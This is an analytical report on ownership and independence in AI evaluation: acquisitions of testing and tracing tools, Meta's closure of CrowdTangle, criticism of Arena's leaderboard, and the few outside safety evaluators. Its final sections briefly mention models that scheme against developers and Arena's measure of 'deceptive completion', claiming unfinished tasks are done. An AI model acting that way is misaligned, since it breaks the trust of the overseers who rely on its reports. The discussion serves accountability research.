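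ClickHouse's interests differ from OpenAI's. It sells data storage and analysis, so it earns more when customers record more traces and keep them longer. It has also bought HyperDX, which monitors ordinary software, and LibreChat, a chat interface for AI models, according to Sacra's *ClickHouse Builds Agent AI Stack*. But ClickHouse isn't entirely separate from the AI developers. The headline of The Information's *Why Revenue Is Hopping at Data Observability Startups* links its growth past $350 million in recurring revenue partly to OpenAI's use of its products. Langfuse's customers may therefore be recording the failures of a company that is important to ClickHouse's revenue. This conflict of interest is weaker than if an AI developer owned Langfuse directly, and ClickHouse would risk losing other customers if it acted on it.

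### Other takeovers

The other buyers include cloud, documentation and software monitoring companies. Moklabs' March 2026 market summary, *AI Observability & LLMOps Market*, covers the deals by CoreWeave and ServiceNow. The main accounts of the Helicone deal are *Two Acquisitions Deep, Two Still Standing* and *Helicone Alternatives 2026* (baeseokjae, 2026). *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reports the largest 2026 deal in the table, and *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reports its completion on 2 October. The table runs to early December 2026.

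| Date | Buyer | Buyer's business | Tool | Promise to customers, or what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CoreWeave | Rents out computing power for AI | Weights & Biases, which tracks model training and monitors AI applications | Moklabs gives a price of about $1.7 billion but no promises |
| 2025 | Anthropic | AI developer | Humanloop, a testing and monitoring platform | Humanloop closed the platform with less than eight weeks' notice |
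| December 2025 | OpenAI | AI developer | Neptune, which tracks model training | Neptune announced that it would wind down its service to outside customers |
| By March 2026 | ServiceNow | Software for managing company IT | Traceloop, a trace recorder | Moklabs gives no promises |
| January 2026 | ClickHouse | Databases | Langfuse | Same cloud service; no planned licence changes |
| March 2026 | Mintlify | Software for technical documentation | Helicone, a trace recorder | Security updates, bug fixes and support for new models; no open-source commitment, according to *Two Acquisitions Deep, Two Still Standing* |
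| March 2026 | OpenAI | AI developer | Promptfoo | Stays open source; continued support for competitors' models |
| August 2026 | Dynatrace | Software monitoring | Arize, which traces and tests AI applications | Arize's chief executive continues to lead the team, according to Whiting |

AI developers took over three suppliers, and two of those suppliers stopped serving outside customers. An AI developer may buy a supplier for its engineers, or to use its tool in the developer's own research, and have no interest in selling the tool. For customers of those two suppliers, closure was a more immediate danger than any interference with the results by the new owner.

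Companies that sell monitoring or data services have more reason than AI developers to keep the testing and monitoring tools they buy going. Dynatrace paid $915 million for Arize, and Arize's free tool, Phoenix, is still being developed. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* (2026), a version released on 30 October made Phoenix more secure for companies that run it themselves. Helicone's buyer is not an AI developer either, however, and baeseokjae reported that Helicone has had only maintenance since the sale. Any pattern is tentative because there are only eight cases.

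### Is the market concentrated?

When ClickHouse bought Langfuse, it described the market as "fragmented", with dozens of suppliers, but thought Langfuse was "pulling ahead". Other counts support the description of the market as fragmented. NeuronFeed's *AI Observability* (2026) tracks 43 startups that have raised a total of $1.1 billion, although it includes companies that check data quality and gives the wrong year for the CoreWeave deal. Agent Security Index, which uses a narrower definition, listed 13 tools in November 2026, ten of which were open source or had an open-source edition.

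Established companies are also entering the market. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) lists products from both startups and leading technology providers. In November, Datadog, which monitors ordinary software, added a way to compare versions of an AI agent on real customer traffic (InfoQ, *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability*, 2026). Large companies can take over the market this way, but for now they give customers more choice.

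Counting suppliers can't settle the question, because concentration depends on their sizes. If 43 vendors had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 233. If one had half the market and the other 42 split the rest equally, it would be:

50² + 42 × (50/42)² ≈ 2,560

The number of vendors is the same, but the second market is well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

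Calculating the real index would require each vendor's share of revenue, or at least of traces stored or tests run. The published user figures are a poor substitute. Langfuse reports users at 129 of the Fortune 500 and Promptfoo at 125 or more, but many of these may be the same companies, since Langfuse records live traffic and Promptfoo mainly tests applications before release. Langfuse's share would probably be larger by installs than by revenue, since it claims more than 50,000 companies as users, while Orrick counted just over 2,000 paying customers in January.

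Market shares also depend on how widely the market is defined. Promptfoo would have a larger share of a market for red-teaming tools than of one that included all monitoring. OpenAI already had a competing product, Evals. If Evals had 5% of the market and Promptfoo 10%, combining them would add 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, just short of the increase needed for the US presumption against a merger. Dynatrace, too, already offered some AI monitoring when it bought Arize.

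The available evidence suggests that customers still have many suppliers to choose from. Vertical integration, a separate issue, has clearly increased, because OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to compare its models with competitors'. A retailer can avoid that tool, but a researcher who relies on other people's published test results can't choose which tool they used.

### What an open-source licence protects

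Promptfoo and the core features of Langfuse use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. If OpenAI put the next version of Promptfoo under a stricter licence, or stopped work on it, anyone could keep using the last open version or develop it as a separate project, known as a fork.

Ecosyste.ms counted 1,947 forks of Promptfoo, or copies of its code, in June 2026. Developers often make a fork just to propose a small fix, so the count doesn't show how many groups are ready to take over the project. Customers can also read the code that scores each answer and check whether it favors OpenAI's models.

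For a trace recorder, the open-source licence is most useful to companies that run the software themselves. ClickHouse says many larger companies, including some in regulated industries, chose to run Langfuse this way. They hold their own traces and could keep using the software if ClickHouse closed the cloud service. They would still depend on ClickHouse's database, but that is also open source.

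A customer of the cloud service has the same right to copy the code, but its access to the traces on ClickHouse's servers depends on its contract. If the retailer lost its account and installed a fresh copy of Langfuse, the software would work but would contain none of the retailer's refund conversations.

A licence also doesn't keep the original developers on a project. The 23 people at Promptfoo and the whole Langfuse team joined the buyers, so anyone who forked either tool would need other engineers to learn the code and keep improving it. Continued work is particularly important for red teaming because attackers keep inventing new tricks. A copy of Promptfoo left unchanged from 2026 would still run in 2028, but it would mostly test for old weaknesses.

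As long as OpenAI leads the project, it can also decide what gets built next. It could keep every promise about the licence and still support its own new models on the day of release but competitors' models a month later. Outside developers could write the missing code, but if OpenAI declined to include it, they would have to maintain it themselves.

Some of the product was never free. According to Sacra, the free version of Promptfoo includes all the ordinary testing features but only limited red teaming. Large customers pay for hosting, support and compliance features, and the right to copy the free code doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep selling them.

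### More testing, by a less independent tester

The best argument for building tests into an agent platform is that more companies would run them. A retailer that has to choose, buy and connect a separate tool may put it off, especially if the agent seems to work. Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argues in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) that large companies already require red teaming and compliance monitoring before they give agents access to live systems. On this view, platforms without these features will lose sales. Webster and D'Angelo also expect to benefit from OpenAI's research on its models. If they find a weakness that affects many applications, OpenAI may be able to fix it in the model for everyone.

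Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with one serious fault. If they have to buy a separate testing tool, 200 of them test, and the tool finds 90% of their faults, or 180. If testing is built into the platform, 800 of them test, and the tool finds 70% of their faults, or 560. The built-in tool therefore prevents far more harm, even though it is less thorough.

But the built-in tool also gives clean reports to 240 companies whose agents have a serious fault, compared with 20 for the separate tool. An engineer who would otherwise have done no testing loses little, unless a clean report makes them less cautious. The reports could badly mislead a regulator or insurer who relies on them. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how much more often customers would test.

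OpenAI has good reasons to want most faults found. If a Frontier agent leaked an insurer's customer records, OpenAI could lose the insurer's business. Its interests are less clear when a test would show that a competitor's model is safer, or would reveal a weakness that is expensive to fix. Then it could bias the results without falsifying anything, for example by developing fewer tests for that weakness or leaving the comparison out of the standard report.

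Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that some companies that use models from several developers will switch to testing tools with no ties to a developer. Promptfoo still works with all the main models, so Sacra sees the problem as one of trust. AI developers have a similar decision to make. According to Promptfoo, both OpenAI and Anthropic use the tool, so Anthropic tests with software its competitor controls. OpenAI wouldn't automatically see the results, because ordinary tests run locally, but it decides how the tool develops.

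A retailer using Frontier could protect itself by running a second tool on the same agent and keeping the results on its own servers. An outsider, such as a regulator, has fewer options. If a regulator received a Frontier report showing that the refund agent had passed, it would need to find out which tests had run and what they had left out. To repeat the tests, it would need access from the retailer and, if they ran only inside Frontier, from OpenAI.

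## CrowdTangle: a research tool owned by the platform it watched

For almost eight years, Facebook owned CrowdTangle, one of the few tools that let outsiders study what spread on Facebook. It counted how people responded to public posts. Facebook broke up CrowdTangle's team in 2021, the year it renamed itself Meta, and closed the tool in August 2024. OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year, so CrowdTangle gives a longer record of what an owner may do when its tool produces embarrassing results.

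### What CrowdTangle measured

CrowdTangle tracked public Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles. It counted each post's reactions, comments and shares, which together make up engagement. Researchers could download a page's entire history as a table. *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (2024) used the page histories of news outlets listed by NewsGuard, a company that rates outlets' reliability. Anyone else with access to CrowdTangle could download the same histories and check the study.

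CrowdTangle didn't show how many people saw a post unless it was a video. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) points out that it also lacked demographic details, so a researcher could count the shares of a false story but couldn't tell whether older people were sharing it more. Academics still used it heavily. The same paper found 2,740 results for "CrowdTangle" on Google Scholar.

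Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and let it run "quasi-independently", according to The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Data Wars*. Facebook encouraged news organisations to use the tool. The journalist Nilay Patel, quoted by Nieman Lab, thought it wanted them to make more stories that would spread on Facebook. Reporters also used CrowdTangle to trace false stories. The disinformation reporter Brandy Zadrozny wrote in 2021 that nearly every big story on the subject in recent years had relied on it in some way.

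### The dispute over the top ten

In 2020, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose began posting a daily list of the ten link posts from US pages that had the most engagement on Facebook. Right-wing commentators often dominated it. On 13 July 2021, Ben Shapiro had four of the ten places.

Facebook objected that engagement was the wrong measure. In *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?*, Schultz (2020), who ran the company's analytics and marketing, argued for measuring reach, the number of users who see a post. If 100,000 people see an angry political post and 5,000 respond, while a million people see a recipe and 2,000 respond, CrowdTangle would rank the political post first, although ten times as many people saw the recipe. Schultz put political content at about 6% of what Americans saw on the site. Roose's lists also left out posts without links. When Schultz ranked US pages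 by engagement with all their posts, Joe Biden and Donald Trump entered the top ten and Shapiro dropped out.

Schultz was right that a list of the most engaging links is a poor guide to what people see. But his lists covered a single week, and Facebook didn't publish reach data regularly, so outsiders couldn't test its account. Some executives proposed adding reach to CrowdTangle, but its chief executive, Brandon Silverman, replied that the team had already tried this and found false and misleading stories near the top of the reach lists too. Nieman Lab had looked at the feeds of 173 people, far too few to settle the argument. Its ranking of the publishers they saw most fell between Facebook's reach list and one of Roose's engagement lists, with mainstream outlets first but some partisan ones also present.

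Facebook checked Roose's figures and found them accurate, so the dispute was about how to interpret them. In September 2020, *The Economist* used CrowdTangle data to argue that Facebook's feed favoured partisan outlets. Gizmodo, summarising the New York Times report, quotes emails that executives exchanged afterwards. Nick Clegg, who led global affairs, complained that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Schultz expected that offering more self-service data would lead to more negative stories, and preferred reports that Facebook compiled itself. A spokesperson said the executives were only discussing how to correct misreadings of the data. Brian Boland, a vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle and left in November 2020, said executives had welcomed its transparency until it brought bad press.

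### From break-up to closure

In April 2021, Silverman told dozens of CrowdTangle employees on a video call that Facebook was splitting them up. Facebook moved the tool to the team that dealt with misinformation and hate speech, and Silverman stopped running it day to day.

That August, Facebook launched a quarterly report on the web domains, links, pages and posts most widely viewed in Americans' feeds (Stepanov, 2021, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*). It used reach, as Schultz had wanted, but Facebook chose what to list. A reporter could search CrowdTangle for a rumour in one town, but a national list of the most popular posts would almost certainly leave that rumour out.

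CrowdTangle became less dependable for researchers well before Meta announced its closure. Silverman left in late 2021 along with others from the team, according to Poynter (2022), and Meta stopped accepting new users. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* reported that the tool had gone 16 months without an update and sometimes broke down, with only a skeleton team of engineers to repair it.

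Meta ended access to CrowdTangle's website, data feed, browser extension and historical data on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The European Commission and a bipartisan group of US lawmakers had warned of the risks, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). A spokesperson told Kroet (2024) that the tool "did not provide a complete picture" of Meta's platforms (*Meta urged to answer EU questions on CrowdTangle*). Meta also told users that the closure would free resources for a new tool, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new data-sharing rules and its own privacy standards.

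These reasons are plausible. Silverman, who favoured openness, acknowledged that sharing data costs money and carries legal and privacy risks. The emails don't prove that Meta closed CrowdTangle to avoid bad press, because the closure came more than three years later and the EU introduced new rules in between. They are better evidence of why Facebook broke up the team.

### What replaced it

The Washington Times (2024) and Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* describe the Content Library in enough detail to compare it with CrowdTangle as of August 2024.

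| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Publishers, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until Meta stopped accepting new users | Researchers at universities and other non-profit research bodies; journalists only from non-profit newsrooms or with a research partner |
| Who approved them | Facebook | A data archive at the University of Michigan, under Meta's eligibility rules |
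| Facebook content | Public pages, groups and verified profiles | Pages, groups, events, and public profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers |
| Measures | Reactions, comments and shares | The same, plus views |
| Export | A page's full history as a table | Limited; users of the data feed had to work in a controlled environment |
| People with access | Tens of thousands | Several hundred |

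The Content Library's view counts address Schultz's main complaint by letting approved researchers study reach as well as engagement. A university archive screens the applications, which makes it harder for Meta to turn away a particular critic. But Meta still wrote the eligibility rules, which excluded reporters at commercial newspapers who had no research partner.

The fall in user numbers overstates the damage to research, because CrowdTangle's tens of thousands of users included publishers who mainly wanted to promote their own stories. But they also included many people who had used it to investigate Facebook. In May 2024, before CrowdTangle closed, a coalition of researchers surveyed some of those affected. It received 36 responses from 34 organisations and found a "widespread impact", according to Tech Policy Press, a member of the coalition. The survey may overstate the impact, because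 organisations that depended on CrowdTangle had the most reason to respond.

There is little evidence on how much the new tool misses. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the coalition, told Engadget that some researchers got fewer than 50 results for searches that had produced hundreds on CrowdTangle. These reports are anecdotal, and the searches may not have covered the same kinds of account.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) made a more systematic check, though of Instagram's and TikTok's research tools, not CrowdTangle. It used fake accounts to record the posts each platform showed users, then looked for the same posts through that platform's research tool. Instagram's tool returned about half of the posts from the Explore feed, which recommends content from accounts a user may not follow. For the posts it returned, it provided 42% of the data fields that Instagram had sent to the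 user's browser. TikTok's tool returned about 75% of posts but only 17% of the fields.

Meta has since changed what its tool covers several times, so the figures may be out of date. CrowdTangle would also have missed many of these posts. But Meta had criticised CrowdTangle for giving an incomplete picture, and the tool that replaced it showed an incomplete picture too.

### A legal right to data

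Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. It applies to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, or about 10% of the population (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Article 40(12) covers data already public on the platform, such as posts on an open Facebook page. The platform must provide it without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and use the data to study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or threats to elections. They don't have to work at a university. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request data that isn't public, which could include internal figures on how a feed ranks posts.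 They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and asks the platform for the data. This second route opened in October 2025.

Article 40 doesn't require Meta to keep any particular tool, so Meta could lawfully close CrowdTangle if it gave researchers adequate access in another way. But when the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, it objected that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle "without an adequate replacement", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*. Meta responded in May by adding 27 live dashboards to CrowdTangle, one for each EU country, so that outsiders could follow the European elections. Meta shut them down with the rest of the tool in August. Two days later, the Commission demanded details of the Content Library, including who could apply and what data they could get,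 according to EU Reporter's *Commission sends request for information to Meta under the Digital Services Act*.

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had breached its duty to give researchers access to data. It said Facebook and Instagram may have made it burdensome for researchers to apply for data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta denied breaking the law.

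That finding is still preliminary. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on a different part of the case, about how users report illegal posts and appeal against removals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that the findings on researcher access remained unresolved. Almost 28 months after CrowdTangle closed, the Commission had neither issued a final decision nor fined Meta over researchers' access to data.

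The Commission has gone further with X, formerly Twitter, which ended free access for academic researchers in 2023. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included obstructing researchers. X then agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape posts (collect them automatically from its pages). X has six months from July 2026 to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit it. The law can therefore restore some access, but X was fined almost two years after formal proceedings began, and researchers who lack access during an election can't later monitor it in real time.

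Researchers elsewhere can't count on the same right. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check whether new limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram work. Meta has agreed to such limits in the United States, subject to court approval, and the UK government expects similar ones.

Article 40 is also starting to apply to AI products. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the duties begin four months later. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the right to public data may be of little use for studying its answers, and access for vetted researchers looks more promising.

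### Open code and closed data

Meta made Facebook harder to study by closing CrowdTangle, without having to delete or alter any posts. People could still read public posts one at a time, but most of CrowdTangle's users could no longer search and count them in bulk. Researchers who had saved their tables kept them, but others could no longer repeat the download. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because it reveals changes to records and no records had to change. Researchers could not simply switch to a competitor either, because any competitor would have needed data from Facebook.

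Some scrutiny continued after CrowdTangle closed. Approved researchers could use the Content Library, and others used fake accounts or asked volunteers to donate their own Facebook data. These methods are slower or cover fewer people, so they can't easily replace a tool that let a reporter check a rumour in minutes.

Promptfoo is harder to withdraw than CrowdTangle was, because its code is open and users can keep running their own copies. CrowdTangle's users had no copy of its code, which would have been nearly useless without Facebook's data anyway. OpenAI's Evals was more like CrowdTangle, because it ran on OpenAI's own platform.

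Open-source testing tools still depend on access to the models they test. A researcher who wants to compare models from OpenAI and Anthropic has to send prompts to both, and either developer could close the researcher's account or forbid the tests in its terms of use. Promptfoo would still run, but it would get no answers from that developer's models.

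## Arena: when one leaderboard becomes the main public measure

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was called LMArena before taking its present name. No AI developer owns it, so no developer can close it as Meta closed CrowdTangle. But it needs developers to supply models, and some now pay for its services. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

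### From votes to ratings

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that Arena has chosen. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both, and sees the models' names only after voting.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that:

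P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, with no ties. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If B also wins 60 of 100 against C, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. A should therefore beat C in about 69% of battles (2.25 / 3.25), even if the two have never been compared directly. With hundreds of models, software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Arena reports them on a scale like the one for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A would be about 70 points ahead of B.

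### Private tests, data and removals

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on Arena. They began investigating after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

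Their best-known finding concerns private tests, in which Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. To count these entries, the team collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and none to universities. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, Meta's total was 43. The count may exaggerate how much more Meta tests than others in a normal quarter, because models sometimes misidentify their makers and Meta was about to launch Llama 4.

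Meta's entry caused a separate dispute because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta publicised was not the one people could download. Willison (2025) quoted Arena as saying that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

Singh and colleagues also found that a few developers received most of the data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena can see every prompt the model receives. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Private entries added to the imbalance because each one collected more prompts. Arena's choice of pairs added to it too. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small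 developer, was 3.3%.

To measure how much Arena data helped, the team trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested the copies on 500 Arena prompts, with another AI model as judge. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the copies had become better at Arena's kind of question but not better in general.

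Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort ratings because users' questions change. The Russian share of prompts grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early would keep a rating that hardly reflected that skill. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones. The lack of notice seems a more serious fault than this fairly small difference, because readers couldn't tell which ratings were out of date.

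### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer privately enters two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. Each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current rules. If the model wins about half its battles, chance typically shifts each copy's measured win rate by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which changes its rating by about 11 points.

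For simplicity, say each score is equally likely to be 11 points too high or 11 too low. Both copies score too low only one time in four. The developer can therefore publish 1,211 three times in four, and has to publish 1,189 otherwise:

(3/4 × 1,211) + (1/4 × 1,189) = 1,205.5

The developer gains 5.5 points on average without improving anything. If the errors follow a more realistic bell curve, the average gain is about 6 points for the better of two copies, 17 for the best of ten and 22 for the best of 27.

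Real model variants are similar, so on a fixed test they tend to miss the same questions, and picking the highest scorer benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 similar variants may need the same correction for selection as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, each variant is tested with different prompts and voters, so its errors are probably closer to independent.

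Singh and colleagues tested the effect of multiple entries on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this.

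Arena denied having a secret policy. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. Arena said Cohere had run nine pre-release tests since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge of favouritism, but a university with only one finished model still cannot test several variants and choose the best.

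Singh and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a simulation in which ten variants added about 100 points. LMArena replied that the researchers had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because elsewhere the same paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the roughly 14 points that the method above gives for that case.

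LMArena added that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, it will be only about 2 points too high after another 9,000. That is true if Arena keeps showing the model, but the developer can announce the higher figure on launch day, when most people are paying attention.

LMArena also pointed out that the two Aya-Vision-8B scores had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. Singh and colleagues already knew there was no real difference because the copies were identical. A developer that can choose the higher of two such scores therefore benefits from luck.

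LMArena said choosing the best variant is useful when the variants really differ, because the public gets a better model. This is a good defence of private testing, but it doesn't explain why the other scores have to stay private once the developer has chosen.

The dispute over open models' share is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, nearly the same as LMArena's figure.

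LMArena correctly said that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not live voters. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data raises a model's Arena score, but the size of the gain is unknown. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. That is reasonable for a free website, but it gives the leading developers more data.

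### What changed in the rules

LMArena promised to mark some scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mark any score that includes votes from before release as preliminary until there are "enough" new votes, however many variants the developer tested. A developer that wants a score before a model's official release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. This requirement would have covered a case like Llama 4 if Meta had requested a score this way.

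Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only the last.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Only the developer gets the results of an anonymous test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs that will reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
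| List every retired model | A public list |

The rules have also become less open in some ways. LMArena's 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. It also said developers testing unreleased models would get samples of no more than 20% of the votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, contains neither commitment and offers the public "a fraction of the data". The current version is the same on both points. Outsiders can read the code that calculates the ratings, but they need the votes to check the results.

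### From university project to $3.1 billion company

Arena had links to companies it ranked even as a university project. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out its method, acknowledges support from Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The founders set up a company in April 2025 and promised that the leaderboard would never favour any developer. According to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, they were already considering charging developers for evaluations.

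The company raised $100 million in May 2025. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) explains why a16z invested and calls the company's evaluations "the de facto standard". The company raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). In October, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that valued Arena at $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January to more than $100 million.

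That revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025 that sells businesses and AI developers detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to models. Felicis said the leading developers were using it. The published totals don't show how much those developers pay compared with other businesses, so it's hard to say how much losing one of them would hurt Arena.

This is a version of the client-pays model, in which the party being checked pays the checker. Arena's public leaderboard is free to enter. Changing a score for a customer would be very risky for Arena, because its reputation for fairness is a large part of what it sells. A more likely problem is that paying developers learn more about what voters like and train their models accordingly, which could raise their rankings without any favour from Arena.

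### Competitors

A new voting site has to attract users and developers at the same time, because users come to try new models for free and developers come because there are enough users to judge them. Yupp attracted 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs but still closed on 31 March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). The data company Scale AI launched a voting leaderboard in September 2025, with contributors in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)). But Meta had bought 49% of Scale three months earlier, so Scale has a closer tie to one of the developers it ranks than Arena does.

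Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, publish results from set tests rather than public votes. Anyone choosing a model in late 2026 can compare those results with Arena's, but the two measure different things, since a model can solve more mathematics problems and still write emails that people dislike. Arena's position is strongest in large-scale public voting, and it has begun to expand beyond that. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", or claiming to have finished a task when it isn't done.

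### Dominance or disclosure?

The inflated scores came mainly from the disclosure rules. A leaderboard with 5% of the audience would produce the same 22-point excess if it let a developer hide 26 of 27 scores. If a monopoly published all 27, readers could correct for the excess. Arena's paid service can't have caused the inflation that Singh and colleagues found, because it launched months after their paper came out.

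Arena's dominance explains more of the data problem. Arena chose which models to show and how much data developers received, but its prompts would hardly have been worth training on if nobody had read the leaderboard. Arena's importance also gave developers a reason to enter so many variants.

More leaderboards wouldn't necessarily prevent inflated scores. With five of the same size, each with a typical error of 11 points, a developer could advertise its highest score and gain about 13 points on average, even if it tested only one variant. Readers could at least look up the other four scores, which they can't do with private tests. Operators of smaller leaderboards might also hesitate to demand full disclosure, in case developers took their models elsewhere. Arena is in a better position to insist on it, because few developers would want to be missing from the best-known ranking.

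## The small group of evaluators that AI developers choose and pay

Arena's visitors can judge a model only by its answers. An outsider needs access inside the company to find out whether a model misbehaves during training or whether a developer follows its own safety rules. In late 2026, few organisations had the skills for this work, and AI developers chose which of them got access.

### Who does the work

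METR, the best-known of these evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies how well AI models can act on their own and whether developers can keep them under control. It assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, studies whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Goodfire, a company, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

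Commercial firms such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen also test AI systems for clients (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security holes. Huo also reported doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

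Evaluation teams are small. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo also promotes its own monitoring tool, Watcher, so it is both an evaluator and a monitoring vendor.

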